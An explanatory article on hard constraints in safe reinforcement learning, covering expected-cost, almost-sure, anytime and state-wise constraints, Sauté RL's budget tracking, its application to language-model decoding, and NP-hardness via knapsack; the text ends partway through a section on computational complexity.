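# Constraints that must hold at every step or with probability one in safe reinforcement learning

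## What does it mean for a constraint to hold at every step or with probability one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. This can lead to harm. For example, an agent rewarded for driving fast may well crash more often. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds limits on harm. Most of the field requires the average harm over many episodes to stay below a chosen limit, but allows single episodes to exceed it. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

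Limiting average harm is sensible for wear on a machine, but not for every kind of harm. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One early release ends the task for good, and being careful in other episodes does not make up for it. For tasks like this, researchers have defined stricter constraints, which must hold at every step or with probability one. These constraints have similar names, but a policy can satisfy one while violating another.

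### The model

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ afterwards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In long or endless tasks, a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. The environment and the policy may both be random, so the return can differ between episodes, and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected return, $J_r(\pi)$.

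A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a limit $d$. The cost can measure fuel use or wear, or it can be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) gives the standard form, in which the agent maximises the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected sum of costs. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the types of constraint differ.

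### Four constraints

An episode has $T$ steps, and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the randomness in the environment and the policy. If there are finitely many possible episodes, every one of them must obey the limit.

| Constraint | Formula | What a single episode may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$ | Exceed $d$ by any amount, if other episodes make up for it |
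| Almost-sure total-cost | $\Pr\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le d\right] = 1$ | Exceed $d$ on the way, if the total comes back down by the end |
| Anytime | $\Pr\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le d \text{ for every } k \le T\right] = 1$ | Spend all of $d$ in one step |
| State-wise | $\Pr\left[c_t \le w \text{ for every } t \le T\right] = 1$ | Pile up a large total in small steps |

An anytime constraint implies the almost-sure total-cost constraint, because the running sum must stay at or below $d$ at every step, including the last. The almost-sure total-cost constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because a quantity that never exceeds $d$ cannot have a mean above $d$. The converses do not hold in general. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching* that the expected-cost limit also averages over starting states, so even the best policy under it can violate the per-step condition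 on individual trajectories.

If costs cannot be negative, the anytime and total-cost constraints are equivalent. The running sum never falls, so if it ends below $d$, it was always below $d$. The constraints can differ if some costs are negative. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) give the example of a car, where fuel use is the cost, tank size is the limit, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, and a route burns 60 litres before the first station, where the car adds 30. The total cost is 30, so the route satisfies the total-cost constraint, but it violates the anytime constraint because the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

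State-wise constraints stand somewhat apart, because they limit each step and not a sum. An episode of 100 steps with a cost of 1 at every step satisfies a state-wise limit of 1 and reaches a total of 100. In the other direction, a total limit of $d$ on non-negative costs keeps each step below $d$, which is usually far too loose to be of use. There is a tighter link if the per-step limit may change over time. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove, for non-negative costs, that the almost-sure total-cost constraint is the same as requiring each step to cost no more than the remaining budget, that is, the cost the agent may still incur in this episode. (Some papers limit only the expected cost of each step, $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le w$, and this weaker constraint again lets single episodes exceed the limit.)

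When a constraint must hold with probability one, it makes no difference whether "for every $t$" is inside the probability, as in the table, or outside it, as in many papers. This is because there are countably many steps, and a countable union of events of probability zero has probability zero. The placement does matter when the constraint only has to hold with high probability. For example, a policy that is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps stays safe for the whole episode only about 37% of the time.

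High-probability constraints, or chance constraints, require something like $\Pr[\sum_t c_t \le d] \ge \eta$ for an $\eta$ below 1. An expected-cost limit can also bound a probability, because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. If each visit costs 1, an expected-cost limit of 0.01 guarantees that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most 1%. Larger limits weaken and eventually remove this guarantee. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) mentions 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks. If every unsafe step costs 1, that limit allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

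### What the difference is worth

A one-decision example shows the difference between limiting expected cost and limiting cost with probability one. A risky action gives reward 10 and cost 10, a safe action gives reward 5 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1. If the policy takes the risky action with probability $p$, the expected reward is $5 + 5p$ and the expected cost is $10p$, so the expected-cost constraint allows $p$ up to 0.1. The best policy under that constraint sets $p = 0.1$ and earns 5.5 on average, but about one episode in ten costs 10, which is ten times the limit. An almost-sure limit of 1 requires $p = 0$, because any positive $p$ would produce some episodes with cost 10. The best policy then earns 5.

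The extra 0.5 comes entirely from randomising, since a policy that always makes the same choice earns 5 under either constraint. McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy under an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy, possibly with a memory of past events, earns at least as much and never spends more. Intuitively, every choice the randomised policy might make must already be within budget, so the agent can pick the most rewarding one every time.

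A strict constraint does not always reduce the reward an agent can earn. In another of McMahan and Zhu's examples, the agent has a budget $B$ and two steps. The first step costs $B$ with probability one half, whatever the agent does, and at the second step the agent may take a large reward at a further cost of $B$. A policy limited only in its average cost can take the reward with probability one half, regardless of the first step's cost. Its expected cost is exactly $B$, but it incurs $2B$ in a quarter of all episodes. A policy that takes the reward only if the first step was free has the same expected reward and never exceeds the budget, but it must remember what the first step cost. By making the first step's cost larger and rarer, McMahan and Zhu show that a policy that is optimal under the average limit can exceed the budget by any amount.

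### A limit of zero

All four constraints are equivalent when costs are non-negative and the limit is zero. A non-negative quantity with mean zero must be zero almost surely, so if $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] = 0$, the total cost is zero almost surely. Every partial sum and every individual cost must then also be zero, which is the state-wise constraint with $w = 0$. Conversely, if every individual cost is zero almost surely, then so are the partial sums and the total, and the expected total is zero.

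Any state-wise constraint can be written as a constraint on expected cost with a limit of zero. The new cost is the excess over the original limit, $\max(0, c_t - w)$, which is never negative and is zero throughout the episode exactly when the original constraint holds. A designer who wants certainty at every step could therefore, in theory, run any off-the-shelf algorithm for expected costs on the excess and set the limit to zero. In practice, these algorithms tend to do badly at a limit of zero because of how they handle limits.

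Most of them put a price on cost. They work with the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

in which $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the reward that one unit of cost takes away. The algorithm alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current price, and it adjusts the price, upwards if $J_c(\pi)$ is above $d$ and downwards if it is below. In the one-decision example the risky action is worth $10 - 10\lambda$ and the safe one 5. The agent always takes the risk when $\lambda$ is under 0.5 and never when it is over. At exactly 0.5 the two actions are worth the same, and the agent can mix them in the proportion that uses up the limit. The right price is therefore 0.5, which is also the reward that one more unit of allowed cost would buy.

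To show that this search works, theorists usually need to know beforehand that the right price is not enormous. Slater's condition supplies the bound. It holds if some policy $\bar\pi$ is strictly inside the limit, with $J_c(\bar\pi) \le d - \xi$ for a margin $\xi > 0$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit and $\lambda^*$ the right price. When strong duality holds (the best Lagrangian value at the right price equals the best constrained return), no policy can score more than $J_r(\pi^*)$ at that price. In particular

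$$J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \xi \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, the safe action has margin 1, and the bound is $(5.5 - 5)/1 = 0.5$, which happens to be exact. When returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes $1/\xi$, which is how *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states it. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) describes the condition as mild, since designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin.

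When the limit is zero, no policy can be strictly below it, because expected cost cannot be negative. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the bound on the multiplier would require dividing by zero. Strong duality can still hold. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves it for one class of problems without Slater's condition, and uses the condition only to bound the multiplier. Without that bound, the correct multipliers can be arbitrarily large. If the limit in the one-decision example is zero, every multiplier of 0.5 or more is correct. Other problems have no correct multiplier at all. Suppose the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $a$ and cost $a^2$. Only $a = 0$ meets a limit of zero, but at any finite multiplier $\lambda$ above 0.5 the agent does best with $a = 1/(2\lambda)$, so raising the multiplier shrinks the violation but never removes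 it.

A zero limit also causes problems when updating the multiplier $\lambda$. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) observe in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that the update is proportional to the total violation, which is never negative at a zero limit. This means $\lambda$ can never decrease, so every accidental violation during training raises it permanently. The gradient that trains the policy grows in proportion to $\lambda$ whenever there are violations, and eventually becomes large enough to make training unstable. An engineer could cap the multiplier, but a cap turns it into a fixed penalty, and without Slater's bound there is no way to know in advance whether the cap is high enough.

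Methods that do not rely on a slowly adjusted penalty weight have a different problem. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, makes small updates to the policy and tries to keep each one within the cost limit. If no small update can do that, CPO takes the one that cuts cost fastest and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues built a small example in which this fails. The agent chooses whether to enter a state that gives reward. Inside, one action is harmless and another sometimes incurs a cost. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. A CPO agent that starts with some probability of each action can never raise its probability of entering, because entering more often also means more exposure to the costly action. If it starts by entering half the time, it ends with at most half the available reward. Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve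 only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to unlearn the costly action first. In finite problems, an idealised version of the method converges to zero cost and the highest reward any zero-cost policy can achieve.

There is also a statistical difficulty. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems where Slater's condition fails and an agent learning from another policy's data cannot ensure zero violation. Some researchers therefore assume a margin. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the best policy stays below the per-step limit by a fixed amount at every step, and compare this to Slater's condition. Because their costs are non-negative, this assumption rules out a limit of zero.

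A state-wise constraint may also have no solution, because an episode can begin in a doomed state, one that meets the constraint now but from which no policy can keep meeting it forever.

### When the constraint must hold, and what enforces it

The formulas above describe one fixed policy, but learning produces a long sequence of policies. Zhao and colleagues divide methods for state-wise constraints by which of these policies must satisfy the constraints. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy them, so the agent may violate them while it learns. Safety during training requires every intermediate policy to satisfy them too. Safety after convergence is often enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, which is the setting Wagner and colleagues assume.

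The survey's other division is by how the agent is built. Structural methods (the survey also calls them hierarchical) pair a policy with a safety filter, which checks the policy's action and replaces it if it is not allowed. End-to-end methods train a single policy without a filter and build the constraint into the learning. The survey has examples of all four combinations of the two divisions.

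| | Structural: policy plus filter | End-to-end: one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after convergence | Conservative Safety Critics: a learned estimate of risk vets each action, and the agent draws again until one passes | Lagrangian training in which a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for each state |
| Safety during training | Implicit safe set algorithm: a simulator looks one step ahead, and a search finds a permitted action close to the proposed one | Start from a policy known to be safe, learn the dynamics from data, and widen the safe region as the model improves |

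Zhao and colleagues find that theoretical guarantees always depend on assumptions about the environment, such as known equations of motion or a perfect simulator. Methods that assume less apply to more systems but give weaker guarantees. An agent that must stay safe during training also explores less than one that may visit unsafe states, which can reduce its reward.

Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms for total costs usually aim for safety after convergence, while algorithms for per-step limits more often aim for safety during training. This is expected because an agent can compare a single step with its limit immediately, while a total depends on everything the policy will do later.

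The labels are less firm than they look in a table. RL-CBF, for example, filters actions with a barrier function (a function of the state whose rate of decrease is limited so that it never becomes negative) while learning part of the dynamics. Zhao and colleagues classify it as safe after convergence, but Wachi and colleagues classify it as safe during training too. Its guarantee requires the known part of the dynamics to be right and the learned part to have accurate error bars, so the label depends on how far one accepts these assumptions.

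## How does tracking the remaining budget turn the constraint into an ordinary learning problem?

Under an expected-cost constraint, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the state (and the time, if the task has a fixed length), although it may have to choose actions at random. When the limit must hold almost surely, the policy may also need to depend on the remaining budget, because an agent can reach the same state at the same time with different amounts left.

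### Why the state and the time are not enough

In McMahan and Zhu's two-step task, now with a budget of 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second step, the agent can either "spend", for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or do nothing.

A policy that sees only the state and the time cannot tell whether the first cost was 0 or 1, so it must spend with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Its total cost then reaches 2 with probability $p/2$. An almost-sure limit of 1 therefore forces $p = 0$, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that remembers the first cost and spends only when it was 0 earns 5 on average.

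McMahan and Zhu use this construction to prove that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily bad under an anytime constraint. The reward of 10 could be any number, so the loss has no upper bound. They also put the random cost at other steps of longer episodes, where a policy that records every cost except that one does just as badly. Training a memoryless policy under a stricter average limit does not help. The average cost in the example is $0.5 + p$, so any average limit above 0.5 lets the policy overspend in some episodes, and a limit of exactly 0.5 makes it earn nothing.

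The agent needs to remember only the total cost so far or, equivalently, the remaining budget. Future rewards and costs depend on the past only through the current state, and the constraint depends on the past only through the total cost. Two histories that reach the same state at the same time with the same total therefore leave the agent the same options. State augmentation adds the total or the remaining budget to the state, so that the current state again contains everything that matters for the next choice, as ordinary learning algorithms require.

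### Sauté RL: a penalty once the budget is gone

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into *SAUTE RL* (short for "safety augmented"), a method that works with almost any learning algorithm. Their agent minimises a non-negative task loss $\ell(s,a)$, which is low where a reward would be high. Each step also has a safety cost $c_t \ge 0$, and the discounted sum of these costs must stay within a budget $d$ almost surely.

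The first step is to track the budget. After $t$ steps the agent has $d - \sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k$ left, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. The method divides this by $\gamma^t$ and calls the result $z_t$. The division leaves the sign alone and gives an update rule that is the same at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $z$ is the remaining budget. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 10 allows a cost of 1 at every step forever, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The update gives $(10 - 1)/0.9 = 10$, so $z$ stays at 10.

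The second step is to put the constraint into the task loss. Costs are non-negative, so once $z$ is negative it stays negative, and the budget holds exactly when $z_t \ge 0$ at every step. The method therefore replaces the task loss by

$$\tilde\ell_n(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} \ell(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ n & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

for some large number $n$. An agent that overspends pays $n$ at every remaining step. No separate constraint is left, only an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the pair $(s,z)$.

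For any finite $n$, Sootla and colleagues show that this process satisfies the Bellman equation. Let $V_n^*(s,z)$ be the lowest expected total loss the agent can achieve from $(s,z)$, and let $\beta$ be the discount factor for the task. Then

$$V_n^*(s,z) = \min_a \Bigl[\tilde\ell_n(s,z,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,V_n^*(s',z')\Bigr],$$

where $(s',z')$ is the pair that follows. In words, the best total is the loss of the next step plus the discounted best total from wherever that step leads. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by estimating such a function, so they apply here without change. The equation also implies that some optimal policy needs to see only $s$ and $z$. The proof assumes a bounded and suitably continuous loss, a compact set of actions, and a next state whose distribution changes continuously with the current state and action. Most simulated control tasks come close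 to this.

As $n$ grows, $V_n^*$ rises and converges to $V_\infty^*$, the value of the problem with an infinite penalty. The exact link to safety holds for this limiting problem. If it has an optimal policy with finite expected loss, that policy is also optimal for the original task under the almost-sure constraint. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected loss infinite, so a policy with finite loss exceeds it with probability zero. For policies that never exceed the budget, the loss is the same in both problems, so the best policy in one is the best in the other. If no policy can keep within the budget, every policy has infinite loss and the theorem does not apply.

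### What a finite penalty gives up

Nobody can train with an infinite penalty, and Sootla and colleagues point out that although the values converge as $n$ grows, the optimal policies need not. With a finite $n$, the agent again weighs the task loss against the penalty. Suppose that at the last decision of an episode, a gamble would reduce the task loss by 10 but exceed the budget with probability $q$, incurring the penalty once. The agent gambles whenever $qn < 10$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, $n$ must be above 10,000 to prevent the gamble. Rarer accidents need larger penalties, so no single value of $n$ is large enough for every problem.

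Discounting makes this worse, because a breach can come long after the choice that caused it. In the earlier example with a budget of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose each step unavoidably costs 1. An agent that spends 1.001 at the first step is then certain to exceed the budget, but $z$ becomes negative only after 88 steps. If the task discount is also 0.9, all the later penalties, discounted to the first step, total less than $n/1000$.

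Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) raise a related theoretical objection in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. In endless discounted tasks, dynamic programming (solving the Bellman equation) cannot in general optimise an objective that depends only on whether a total has crossed a threshold. This does not contradict the result for finite $n$, and it is consistent with a remark in the appendix to the Sauté paper that the Bellman equation needs additional assumptions when the loss can be infinite.

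Their more practical complaint is that the penalty is flat. Exceeding the budget by 0.1 or by 50 gives the same penalty of $n$ per step, so an agent that is over the budget gets little indication of which changes would bring it closer. They describe an alternative, proposed by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, that penalizes the agent in proportion to the cost. When the agent first exceeds the budget, the penalty covers all the cost so far, and after that it covers each new cost. This ranks bad episodes by how bad they are, but it creates a jump in the loss at the boundary that a neural network has to learn.

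### How well it works in simulation

Sauté RL is a wrapper around the simulator. It appends $z$ to what the agent observes and swaps the loss when $z$ turns negative, so the learning algorithm needs almost no modification. Sootla and colleagues tried it with three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC, and with two methods that learn a model of the environment. They trained each with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 100 episodes (25 for one of the model-learning methods). They set $\gamma = 1$ for the safety cost throughout.

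In the simplest task, a motor swings a pendulum upright, and the agent incurs a cost of up to 1 per step while the pole is near an angle 25 degrees from vertical. The three wrapped standard algorithms stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode, while CPO and the same three algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier instead of the wrapper each exceeded it in some episodes.

A double pendulum experiment showed more clearly how a limit on average cost can fail to control individual episodes. The pendulum's physics is deterministic, so episodes differ mainly in where they start. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so they met the limit on average while the cost of single episodes varied widely. The wrapped TRPO performed best overall.

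The experiments also tested each component on its own:

- With $z$ in the state but the original loss, the agent behaved much like an unconstrained one, as one would expect.
- With the reshaped loss but without $z$, the agent on the double pendulum became too cautious. It left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. This is the two-step example in a larger form, since an agent that cannot see its budget has to act as if little were left.
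- On the single pendulum, removing $z$ did little harm. Every episode started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each moment was nearly the same too, and seeing it added little information. A benchmark with little variation between episodes can therefore hide the value of tracking the budget.

Since the budget is only the starting value of $z$, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 and tested at 40 and 80 did about as well as policies trained for those budgets, but some of their episodes exceeded the budget. Drawing the starting budget at random between 5 and 100 during training improved compliance.

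In theory the penalty $n$ should be as large as possible, but in practice it had to be chosen with care. On the double pendulum with a budget of 40, the mean task loss (lower is better) improved from about −75 at $n = 0$ to −84 at $n = 1000$, then worsened to −76 at $n = 100{,}000$. The largest penalties also brought more episodes with extreme costs. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical trouble, since the ordinary loss per step lies between 0 and 1 and a network has to fit both that and the much larger penalty. Even at $n = 0$, 95% of episodes stayed within the budget. In that task an agent normally earns something at each step, so getting zero at every step after overspending is already a penalty.

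The hardest tests used Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot drives to a goal past a hazard and observes dozens of sensor readings. With a budget of 20, the wrapped algorithm matched Lagrangian TRPO's task reward in most episodes. It went over the budget in a few episodes, and in a few others the agent gave up most of the task reward, apparently to stay safe, which lowered its average. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO earned more task reward on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

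### Do clean test runs show safety with probability one?

Running 500 test episodes without a violation does not show that a policy satisfies the constraint with probability one. A policy that overspends in 0.6% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 500 without a violation. The 500 episodes also come from five separately trained policies, so each was tested on only 100, which at 95% confidence rules out only violation rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation. This calculation does not apply to Safety Gym, where the tests found violations.

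The theorem does not cover the trained policies, because it applies to the exact solution of the problem with an infinite penalty, and the experiments used a neural network trained with a finite one ($n = 200$ on the double pendulum). The evidence supports only the claim that Sauté RL makes violations much rarer than limits on average cost do in fairly small simulated tasks.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires give a more direct measurement of how much rarer. Their own method also tracks the remaining budget (without discounting, which worked much better in their tests than the discounted version). It keeps reward and cost separate, learns the whole distribution of an episode's total cost $C$, and requires

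$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\, C - b)\bigr] \le 0$$

for a budget $b$. This is again an expected-cost constraint with a limit of zero, so it holds only if $C \le b$ almost surely, and the multiplier can never come down. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add a small tolerance to get around this, and so give up exactness.

The experiments tested several versions on a task in which a simulated car drives past hazards to reach goals. The budget was 25, and there were five seeds with 1,000 episodes each.

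| Agent sees remaining budget | What the method limits | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes, trained for one budget | Excess over the budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes, trained for many budgets | Excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Showing the agent its remaining budget made no difference to violations when the method limited only the average cost, because the agent had no reason to use the information. Even the strictest version exceeded the budget in 7 of 1,000 episodes, although its mean cost was barely above a tenth of the budget. It also reduced the return by nearly a fifth.

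### Tightening the budget during training

Sauté RL aims at a safe final policy and does nothing to prevent violations while the agent learns. The same group addressed these violations in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), after noticing that training with a small budget usually produced smaller bursts of cost. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts training with a budget well below the real one and raises it gradually. Tracking $z$ makes this easy, because changing the budget only changes the starting state for the same policy.

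Simmer can choose the next budget in two ways. The first uses a PI controller, a standard tool from control engineering. It compares the cost observed in the last round of training with a planned schedule, then changes the budget by a multiple of the current gap plus a multiple of the sum of recent gaps. The second divides the possible budgets into levels and uses a separate, small learning algorithm to decide whether to move up a level, stay or move down. Its reward is highest for moving down after a violation and for moving up when costs are well below the limit.

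On the pendulum, both versions of Simmer exceeded the budget in far fewer training episodes than plain Sauté training. The controller did better, but it needs more prior knowledge because somebody has to write the schedule. Neither version avoided the initial burst of violations, which the paper calls inevitable for an agent that starts without knowledge of its environment. The paper offers no provable guarantee. Simmer also needs more training data, since it effectively learns a series of policies.

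The paper also claims that tracking the budget is useful even when the limit applies only to the average cost. It gives the example of a robot that can cross a hazard by two intersecting paths, each within the budget. A robot that switches paths at the intersection exceeds the budget, so it must know which path it took to get there. In the pendulum task, a Lagrangian method given $z$ kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout training, while the same method with the same settings but without $z$ had trouble converging. One likely reason is that costs in these tasks are rare, and an agent without $z$ learns about them only after the episode, while $z$ shows at every step how close the limit is.

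### Language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so writing is also a sequence of decisions. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the Sauté construction to this process in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a second model scores the harmfulness of the partial text as a non-negative cost. The remaining budget $z$ starts at 10 and falls as harmful text accumulates.

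Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its possible responses. It samples several continuations of a fixed length, scores them, keeps the best few and continues from those. A small network, the critic, provides the score using the language model's internal activations and $z$. It predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and estimates how useful it will be. If the budget prediction is 0.5 or lower, the continuation receives the penalty $n$. If no continuation passes, the search blocks the tokens from the failed ones and samples again.

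Ji and colleagues prove a version of the Sauté theorem for this setting, under the same condition that an optimal policy with finite loss exists. They tested the system on a standard set of prompts for judging safety. Every response stayed within the budget with Beaver-7B, a model that had already undergone safety training, and 91.04% did with Alpaca-7B, which had not. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B responses therefore broke a limit that the paper's title describes as holding almost surely. The theorem applies to the exact solution, which the system approximates with a learned critic and a limited number of samples. The paper also paraphrases "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is weaker than probability one.

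"Safe" here also means safe according to the cost model, so a harmful response counts as a success if the cost model scores it too low. The tests did not cover jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A language model does have an advantage over a robot, because a developer can check its finished response before anyone reads it. Returning a fixed refusal whenever every candidate fails the check would keep each response within the budget as the cost model measures it, provided the refusal itself scores low enough.

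The flat penalty also caused a problem in this paper. Adding $z$ was useless for decoding methods that choose one token at a time without looking ahead. Before the budget runs out, $z$ has no influence on the choice, and afterwards nothing the method writes can restore the budget.

### Forbidding actions instead of penalising them

McMahan and Zhu also track the remaining budget, but they remove every action that could overspend it instead of adding a penalty. They prove that solving the resulting problem gives an optimal policy for the anytime constraint. Their method also handles negative costs such as refuelling, which the Sauté construction does not.

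The construction works forwards in time from a single pair, the starting state and a total cost of 0. For each pair, it keeps only the actions that cannot push the total over the budget. Each next state and new total that a kept action can produce becomes a pair for the next step. Working forwards lists only totals that can occur, whereas pairing every state with every real number would give an infinite set.

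In the two-step example, the total starts at 0. Any action is acceptable at the first step, since it costs at most 1, and the total at the second step is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the agent may spend or not. If it is 1, spending would bring it to 2, so the agent can only do nothing. An ordinary planning algorithm then works back from the end. It finds that the second step has a value of 10 when the total is 0 and a value of 0 when the total is 1. The value at the start is therefore 5, which is the best any policy can do.

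To enforce the constraint exactly, the agent must know every cost an action can produce, including the very unlikely ones, so that it can decide which actions to remove. An agent that learned the possible costs from experience would need to exceed the budget at least occasionally, and McMahan and Zhu leave learning without violations as an open question.

The check looks only one step ahead, so a pair can pass it and still have no action available. Suppose a car has 20 litres left at a junction. One road uses 15 litres and ends in a village without a fuel station, and every road out of the village needs at least 10. The check allows the first road, but the car then reaches the village with 5 litres left and cannot leave. Planning gives such a pair a value of minus infinity, which passes back to any action with a positive chance of leading there, so the optimal policy takes another road. A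 learner that has not yet learned this can still drive to the village. The same can happen under Sauté RL, where the penalty has not begun in the village because $z$ is still positive.

McMahan and Zhu show that there are no dead ends if every state offers an action that uses none of the budget. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) makes this assumption for a limited supply of interventions in a changing system. Doing nothing is always possible and uses no budget, so it is enough to block actions that would exceed the remaining budget. The paper distinguishes this budget from safety limits on the system itself, such as limits on a patient's blood sugar, where doing nothing may cause harm.

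If no zero-cost action exists, the agent needs to know the smallest budget with which some policy can satisfy the constraint from each state. A state paired with a smaller remaining budget is a dead end. Castellano and colleagues studied this minimum budget in 2022 for costs of 0 and 1. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), their guarantee for learning it from samples assumes that every possible event has at least some fixed probability. Without such an assumption, an agent could miss a rare accident no matter how many samples it sees. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. It defines which states remain feasible with which budgets and removes actions accordingly.

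Tracking the remaining budget is manageable when only a few different cost totals can occur. If every cost is 0 or 1, ten steps produce at most eleven totals, but with arbitrary costs the number of totals can double at every step.

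## How hard is it to compute the best policy under an exact constraint?

If the number of totals doubles at every step, an exact method may have to track about a billion of them after 30 steps. McMahan and Zhu show that no algorithm, even one that avoids listing every total, can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description.

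### The knapsack problem

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within a weight limit. Any knapsack problem can be written as a Markov decision process with one state, two actions and one step per item. At each step the agent takes or leaves the item. Taking it earns its value as reward and incurs its weight as cost, while leaving it gives zero reward and zero cost. The budget is the weight limit.

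Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three items:

| Item | Weight (cost) | Value (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

Item A has the best value per unit of weight, but taking it leaves only 4 units, too little for B or C, so the agent ends with 9. The best policy takes B and C instead and earns 14 with a total weight of exactly 10. There are only eight selections to check with three items, but about $10^{15}$ with 50.

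An algorithm that solved every anytime-constrained problem quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. McMahan and Zhu conclude that the anytime-constrained problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) even with one state, two actions, and costs and rewards that are non-random, non-negative integers. It stays hard if the policy must be a list of actions, one per step, or if rewards and costs never change over time, provided in the latter case that there are more states than steps.

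Randomising makes the problem tractable under an expected-cost constraint but not under an anytime constraint. A policy that always takes A and takes B with probability 0.8 has an expected cost of $6 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$ and an expected reward of $9 + 0.8 \times 7 = 14.6$. This is the highest expected reward possible under an average limit of 10, and a linear program finds the policy in polynomial time. But the policy violates an anytime limit of 10, because four in five episodes cost 11.

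No other randomised policy helps either, because McMahan and Zhu showed that some deterministic policy always earns at least as much reward without using more of the budget. Any randomised solution to a knapsack problem therefore yields an ordinary selection of items worth at least as much.

Randomising also makes the expected-cost problem easy. A deterministic policy in this one-state problem has the same cost in every episode, so a limit on its average cost is the same as the knapsack limit.

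### With two budgets, even finding a safe policy is hard

With one budget, it is easy to find a policy that obeys the limit. McMahan (2024) points out in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the policy with the lowest worst-case total can be computed by working backwards from the last step. If that policy breaks the limit, every policy does.

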